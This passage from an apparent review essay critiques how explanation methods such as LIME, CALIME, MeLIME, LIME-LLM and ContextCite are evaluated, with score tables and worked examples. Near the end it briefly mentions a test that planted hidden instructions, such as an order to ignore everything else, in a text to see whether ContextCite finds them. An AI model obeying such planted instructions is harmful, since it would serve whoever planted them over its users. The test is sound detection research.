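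Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%. Some of these explanations are clearly bad, such as the gradient explanations for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, with a win rate of 29.5%. But nine of the 18 have win rates between 45% and 50%, and sampling error could account for much of their difference from 50%. Basu and Chakraborty describe all 18 as worse than random, which is too strong for the ones near 50%.

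LIME appears only in an additional test on BERT. These are the sufficiency scores, where higher is better because they measure how much of the prediction survives:

| Task | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.617 | 0.492 | 0.398 | 0.394 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.385 | 0.519 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.450 | 0.406 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
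| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.079 |

LIME came first on two tasks and last on two others, so a comparison that used only one of these datasets could have ranked it first or last. LIME may have needed more perturbations for the longer texts, but the paper doesn't give its settings.

Even on the short film reviews, LIME's explanations were significantly better than random ones for only 11.4% of the texts, and on the other four tasks for 0%. The zeros are weaker evidence against LIME than they seem. With 100 random selections, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and Basu and Chakraborty also correct for testing many texts at once. If they applied the correction to all 500 texts of a dataset together, no result counts as significant unless at least 50 texts reach that smallest value. A method that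 beat every random selection on 40 texts would then score 0%.

### Explanations that ought to fail

Random explanations can also reveal a faulty test. Kumar and Ahuja study explanations of image networks in which each property is a direction in the network's internal representation, with a number for its importance. The weights of the network's last layer give them one perfect explanation. They make two worse ones from it, the first by randomising only the importance numbers and the second by randomising the directions as well. A sound measure should score the perfect explanation highest and the second randomised one lowest.

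A measure from the work on ConceptSHAP scored the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains a small network to reconstruct the original output from the explanation. The reconstruction matched the original network's top answer in 97.6% of cases for the random explanation and 9.0% for the perfect one. A second measure gave 100% to both the perfect explanation and the one with random importance numbers, because it never uses those numbers.

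Kumar and Ahuja propose a simpler measure, SURF. It multiplies the strength of each property in the image by its importance, adds the results and compares the totals with the network's outputs for all classes. One of its two scores is the share of probability on the wrong classes. This share was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importance numbers and 0.883 with everything random.

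They then tested seven existing methods on a network that recognises objects. One, HU-MCD, agreed with the network's top answer 99.7% of the time but put 38% of the probability on the wrong classes. A method can therefore match the top answer and still make large errors. Sparse autoencoders, which find properties automatically, had the lowest error, at 0.195.

SURF is also biased, because it adds up weighted properties just as the last layer does and penalises a method whose importance numbers have the right order but a different scale. Kumar and Ahuja defend the simple sum as the calculation a reader would do in their head. The benchmark doesn't include LIME, but its sanity check would suit any test of LIME. If shuffling LIME's weights hardly changes the score, the test isn't measuring the weights.

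### Agreement with human highlights

Many text datasets come with highlights, words that people marked as the reason for the right answer. Scoring an explanation by its overlap with these highlights is easy and doesn't require deleting any words. But people mark the words that would convince them, which may not be the words the model uses. For the newsgroup classifier, a person would highlight words about religion, so an explanation that correctly pointed to "Posting" would score lower than one that wrongly pointed to "God".

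Basu and Chakraborty compared this overlap with their win rates for three models on e-SNLI, and every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value. They could have missed a weak correlation of up to about 0.14, and they looked at only one dataset. Still, knowing how well an explanation matched the human highlights would have barely helped predict whether it passed the deletion test. Overlap measures plausibility, so a method that beats LIME on it produces explanations closer to what people expect.

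### What a comparison should report

A reader can interpret a win over LIME only if the paper reports a few things:

- **Samples.** The paper should give the number of perturbations and how often each method ran the model. Otherwise LIME may have lost because it had too few.
- **Kernel width.** Some weights change sign with the width, so results at several widths are better than results at the default alone. If the researchers tuned their own method, they should tune LIME as well.
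- **Replacement value.** Deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder give the model different inputs and can give different weights.
- **Repeated runs.** A lead of two points means little if LIME's own score varies by three points from run to run.
- **A random baseline.** Random explanations of the same length show how much of a score comes without any knowledge of the model.
- **An independent test.** At least one test should avoid the operations that either method uses to build its explanations. Models with known features can provide one, and so can people who predict outputs on ordinary inputs.

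Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's neural decision trees, for example, beat LIME's linear surrogate on most of the paper's datasets, and the paper reports repeated runs. But it measures fidelity by R² on the perturbations, which is close to what both surrogates are fitted to maximise. The higher score shows that the trees fit those artificial rows better, but they may not be better at predicting the model's output for real applicants.

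*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) uses LIME as a standard to match. It trains a network to produce importance scores for words without any perturbations, and reports more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP. This supports the claim that the network can replace slower methods, but it can't show that the explanations are faithful, because copying one of LIME's errors also raises the agreement. In a further test, removing the important words lowers accuracy by a similar amount for all three methods, but this test relies on deleting words, as LIME does.

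*LIME-LLM* (2026), which fills gaps in the text with fluent words, reports a ROC-AUC 34% to 135% higher than standard LIME's. ROC-AUC measures how well the weights separate the words labelled as important from the rest. Computing it doesn't require deleting or rewriting any words, so it meets the condition of independence, but if the labels come from people, it measures plausibility. The results also show why a random baseline matters. ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, so LIME scored at most 0.43 where the new method scored 135% higher. Ranking the words at random would score about 0.5, which is also higher than LIME's score.

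## Can LIME be improved by changing how it perturbs the input?

LIME and explanations that change a property differ in what they change, what they replace the old value with, and what else they allow to change. Several variants of LIME remove some of these differences by altering only the perturbations and keeping the linear surrogate. Most variants are designed to solve other problems. Knab and colleagues sort the problems that variants address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and a variant could do well on all five even if its weights did not measure the effect of any property.

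### Columns that change together

Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, alter which other features change when one feature is perturbed. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 24-year-old with a high-school education. LIME might give education the largest weight, based on perturbed inputs in which the applicant is still 24 but has a doctorate. If education depends on age among the bank's customers, such applicants are implausible.

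Their variant, CALIME, changes only how LIME perturbs the input. It first runs a causal discovery algorithm on part of the data to find which columns influence which. It then learns a distribution for each column that has no causes in the table, and a regression that predicts each of the others from its causes. To perturb the input, it draws new values for some of the columns without causes and recomputes the columns that depend on them. The applicant's education can then change only if their age does.

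The new customers are more plausible, but they aren't counterfactual versions of the applicant. Cinquini and Guidotti describe a 34-year-old with an education level of 6.5 who becomes a 32-year-old with a doctorate (level 8). If education rises with age, getting younger should have lowered the level. The regression predicts a typical level for the new age and doesn't account for the 34-year-old having less education than is typical. Pearl's procedure would keep that shortfall as part of the noise.

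CALIME can also make it harder to see which columns f uses. Suppose that f uses education and ignores age, and that education rises in a straight line with age in the perturbations. A surrogate that puts its weight on age then fits as well as one that puts it on education. If the two columns are on the same scale, the Lasso penalty is also the same for both surrogates. LIME's independent sampling would correctly give age a weight of zero. CALIME's weight for age also doesn't measure the total effect of age, because the surrogate can assign part of that effect to education.

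The discovery algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If age and savings are linked only by the district where customers live, and the table has no column for district, CALIME may draw an arrow between them even though neither affects the other. It also accepts only continuous columns, so it can't use an applicant's occupation. Cinquini and Guidotti report better fidelity and stability than LIME's on five public datasets, including measurements of banknotes and wines, but neither measure shows whether the arrows are right.

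### Realistic neighbours

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj et al., 2020) addresses the out-of-distribution problem without a causal graph. For tables, it picks training examples near the input and adds a little noise to them. If there are many columns, it first compresses them into a few dimensions. For images, it trains a network that turns a picture into a short code and back, then varies the code slightly. For text, it replaces a random word with one that has a similar embedding. It keeps adding perturbations until the surrogate's weights and error stabilize.

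The clearest example in the MeLIME paper is a spiral. A neural network takes a point (x₁, x₂) near the curve and predicts the length of the spiral up to that point. Around the point (0, 8) the curve runs almost horizontally, so the length depends mostly on x₁. LIME ranked x₂ as more important because many of its perturbations lay off the spiral, where the network had no training data. MeLIME, whose perturbations stayed close to the curve, ranked x₁ first and correctly showed that the length falls as x₁ rises.

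Botari and colleagues derived the correct answer from the spiral's equation rather than from the network. This is reasonable here because the network's R² on held-out points was 0.999. LIME may still have described the network accurately at points off the curve, but few people would want explanations of those points.

Realistic perturbations can make LIME's explanations less accurate when inputs are strongly correlated. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are always equal and f uses only the first. Realistic perturbations would include (0, 0) and (1, 1) but never (0, 1) or (1, 0), so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 would fit perfectly. With a small ridge penalty, LIME would give each input a weight of 0.5, so half the credit would go to an input that f ignores. To find out which of the two f uses, someone has to run it on a combination of values that doesn't occur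 in the data.

For text, using embeddings to choose replacement words creates a different problem. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so the replacement for "good" may be "great" or "bad". The weight LIME gives "good" depends on which of them is chosen more often.

### Filling the gaps with a language model

LLiMe (Angiulli et al., 2025) uses a language model to paraphrase the text. The perturbations are fluent, but *LIME-LLM* argues that a free paraphrase can change the grammar, vocabulary and tone at once. If "rude waiter" becomes "the staff could have been warmer", the surrogate can't separate the effect of losing "rude" from the effect of the milder tone.

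LIME-LLM therefore fixes which words may change before any rewriting. For the lobster review it would work like this:

1. Draw a mask, for example one that keeps everything except "excellent" and "rude".
2. Have a language model fill the gaps and leave the other words exactly as they are. Each mask produces one text. The main tests use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic.
3. For ten of the 20 texts, ask for words that preserve f's predicted label. For the other ten, ask for words that push the text towards a different label.
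4. Run f on all 20 texts.
5. Weight each text by its similarity to the original, averaging a measure of shared words and a measure based on sentence embeddings.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the masks and f's outputs.

When the goal is to change the label, the masks are more likely to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. The prompt also includes an instruction not to use synonyms for these words, because a language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the label unchanged.

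One request produces all 20 texts, and 150 explanations took 58 minutes, while LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours. But 20 texts are few for a regression. The surrogate for a 20-word sentence has 21 unknowns, counting the intercept. Many surrogates therefore fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which one is selected.

### A baseline below chance

The test of LIME-LLM covers 50 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, half of them positive in this sample. From HateXplain, a collection of social-media posts, the researchers took only hateful and offensive ones, and from CoLA, which is about grammar, only unacceptable sentences. BERT classifiers had labelled all 150 texts correctly. The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a word people highlighted gets a higher weight than a word they didn't:

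| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The reported gains of 34%, 87% and 135% over LIME are arithmetically correct. But LIME's score of 0.255 on CoLA means it ranked the highlighted word lower in about three of every four pairs.

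*LIME-LLM* attributes this score of 0.255 to deleting words, which produces broken sentences that carry no signal about grammar. But weights with no signal would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.255 requires a fairly strong signal in the wrong direction. Partition SHAP also removes words, yet it scored 0.544 on the same sentences.

Reversing the sign of every weight raises a ROC-AUC of 0.255 to 0.745, and raises LIME's ROC-AUC on HateXplain from 0.336 to 0.664. Both reversed scores are higher than LIME-LLM's.

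The signs could be reversed if LIME explained the wrong class. According to the LIME package's documentation, the text explainer explains class 1 unless the user requests another, whatever f predicted. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, lists HateXplain's classes as 0 for hate speech, 1 for normal and 2 for offensive. A default run on a hateful post would therefore explain the class "normal", and a slur would get a negative weight. In the usual coding of CoLA, class 1 means acceptable, so every explanation in this test would have the wrong sign too. In SST-2, class 1 usually means positive, so the explanations would have the right sign for half the reviews, which would give an average near 0.5.

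This fits all three of LIME's scores, but it is a conjecture. The paper says LIME ran with default parameters but doesn't say which class it explained, and the code will be available only if the paper is accepted. The paper also gives a kernel width of 0.75, whereas the default in LIME's code for text is 25. A wrong width can change the sign of some weights, but it wouldn't obviously reverse most of them on two datasets and leave the third at chance. Running LIME again on the predicted class would settle the question. Until someone does, the gains of 87% and 135% are not evidence that fluent perturbations beat deletion.

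LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients, a comparison that doesn't depend on LIME's settings, is between 0.016 and 0.058. With only 50 texts per dataset and no confidence interval for LIME-LLM, the smallest of these differences is weak evidence that it is better. On another measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, LIME-LLM scored 0.425 on SST-2, below both Integrated Gradients (0.483) and Partition SHAP (0.455). LIME-LLM's performance also depends on the language model it uses. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, its ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578.

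LLiMe's scores are all below 0.5 too. It failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. If the researchers left those posts out, its HateXplain score is based on seven texts.

It is also unclear where some of the highlights came from. The main text of *LIME-LLM* describes human annotations for the test texts from SST-2 and CoLA, but an appendix describes two people checking highlights produced by a language model. An earlier Claude model had done best in a trial of possible annotators, so a method that uses Claude to fill the gaps could have an advantage. Any advantage is probably small, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash did as well as Claude on SST-2, though worse on CoLA.

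### Choosing perturbations by their outcome

LIME resembles a randomised trial because it draws its masks without regard to f's output. LIME-LLM generates half its texts to get a particular output from f, which is like choosing the placebo in a trial to make the patients worse.

Suppose the review is "a superb dinner" and f returns 0.9 for every text written to stay positive and 0.1 for every text written to become negative. "Superb" is an obvious sentiment word, so the masks cover it in all ten negative texts and in only two of the positive ones. They cover "dinner" in half of each group, split evenly between texts with and without "superb". For simplicity, all texts have equal weight.

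The eight texts that keep "superb" have an average output of 0.9. The 12 without it average (10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9)/12 = 0.23, so the weight of "superb" is the difference, 0.67. The average output is 0.5 both with and without "dinner", so its weight is 0.

Now suppose the masks cover "dinner" in all ten negative texts and "superb" in half of each group. The language model can still make the ten texts negative, for instance by writing "a superb waste". If f returns 0.1 for those texts as well, "dinner" gets a weight of 0.67 and "superb" gets 0. These weights result from the earlier guess about which words matter, not from any change in the classifier.

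If the masks were chosen without any preference for important words, they would be unrelated to the requested label. If the language model then always achieved that label, every weight would be zero on average, so only its failures could provide a signal. For example, if a text has to keep "superb" and f stays positive even though the requested label was negative, that is evidence of how f responds to "superb".

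To separate the two sources, one could replace f's outputs with the labels requested from the language model (1 for the predicted label, 0 for the other) and refit the surrogate. The new weights would depend on f only through its original prediction and any earlier attributions used to choose the masks. If they agreed with the human highlights about as well as LIME-LLM's weights do, the agreement would come mostly from the masks and the language model's choice of which words to change. This is plausible, because people probably highlight the same words that a writer would change to reverse a review's sentiment.

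### Explaining generated text

Researchers also apply LIME's fitting step to language models that write summaries or answers. These models give no class probability to explain, their input may be a long article, and each run can cost money. Changing the perturbations can at least reduce the cost.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes MExGen, a framework that first turns the model's output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, the number is the average log-probability of the words in the original output, given the perturbed input. Otherwise, the model generates a new output from the perturbed input, and the number is its similarity to the original output. The explanation depends on how similarity is measured. For example, "the road is open" and "the road is closed" share most of their words. If the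 measure treats them as similar, the explanation would give little weight to the input sentence that changed one into the other.

MExGen first assigns weights to whole sentences, then divides only the most interesting ones into phrases or words. Its version of LIME, C-LIME, limits the number of perturbations to a multiple of the number of parts. With a multiple of ten, an article of 30 sentences would need 300 runs instead of 5,000. C-LIME also changes only a few parts at a time, so its perturbations stay close to the input and the fit is more local than LIME's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that, in tests on summaries and question answering, their explanations ranked the parts that matter to the output higher than two existing methods did.

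*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which sentences of a supplied text led a model to make a statement. It repeatedly deletes a random set of about half the sentences and records the probability p that the model would still produce the statement. It then fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which suit a sum of weights better than p does because they have no upper or lower limit. It uses no kernel, so all perturbations count equally.

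In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results. The Lasso can produce a useful answer if nearly all the true weights are close to zero, and in this case two sentences accounted for most of the response. If a summary depended slightly on every sentence, 32 runs would not be enough.

| Method | Part changed | Score fitted | Runs of the model |
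|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text default | word | class probability | 5,000 |
| LIME-LLM | word, with a fluent replacement | class probability | 20 |
| C-LIME | sentence, then phrase or word | log-probability of the output, or similarity to it | for example 10 per part |
| ContextCite | sentence | ln(p/(1 − p)) for the statement | 32 to 256 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues claim to find the sentences that cause a model's statement, as opposed to those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the text supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it. Deletion suits this question well, because a user may want to know what the model would have written without a particular sentence. An article with one sentence missing is also usually an ordinary article, although a pronoun may no longer refer to anything.

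ContextCite's weights, like LIME's, are averages over perturbations. Suppose that two sentences both give the date of an event, and that the fitted score is 4 if at least one of them is present and −4 if neither is. Deleting either one from the full text changes nothing, so someone who relied on single deletions would conclude that neither sentence mattered. In ContextCite's perturbations, deleting one lowers the score by 8 when the other is also missing, which happens half the time, so each gets a weight of about 4.

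ContextCite did as well as or better than the other methods in tests on two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Those tests deleted sentences and measured the change in probability, which is also how ContextCite computes its weights. In a more convincing test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted the cause by inserting hidden instructions into the text, such as an order to ignore everything else. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

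Later work has changed the choice of input parts and the amount of computation more than the fit of the surrogate model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies ContextCite's procedure to single tokens. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one part at a time, sometimes by substituting a smaller model for the one being explained. Smaller substitutes gave attributions that matched the original model's less closely. *CafGa* (Boyle and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the parts. People rated its explanations as more useful than MExGen's, but this doesn't show that they were more faithful.

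### Parts that are properties

Fluent replacements for a word still don't change a property in a controlled way. A language model might replace "rude" in the lobster review with "friendly", which makes the service good, "slow", which leaves it bad, or "tall", which removes the information about it. Suppose that f returns 5, 4 and 4.5 stars for these versions and 4 for the original. If all three replacements are equally common, the average without "rude" is 4.5, and the word's weight is about −0.5. This weight combines the effects of all three replacements, although only "friendly" changes the service from bad to good.

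One can avoid this by listing properties instead of words in the interpretable representation. For the lobster review, the mask would have entries for food, ambiance, service and noise, and "off" would mean a stated alternative, such as good service instead of bad. A person or a language model would rewrite the whole review to match each mask. Four properties allow only 16 versions, fewer than the 20 texts LIME-LLM generates for each explanation. If all versions counted equally, the surrogate's weight for service would be the average effect of that change over all combinations of the other three properties. With a narrow kernel, this weight would approach the individual effect, with the sign reversed.

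The 15 new reviews are then hard to write, because the writer has to decide what else a change in the service would have altered.
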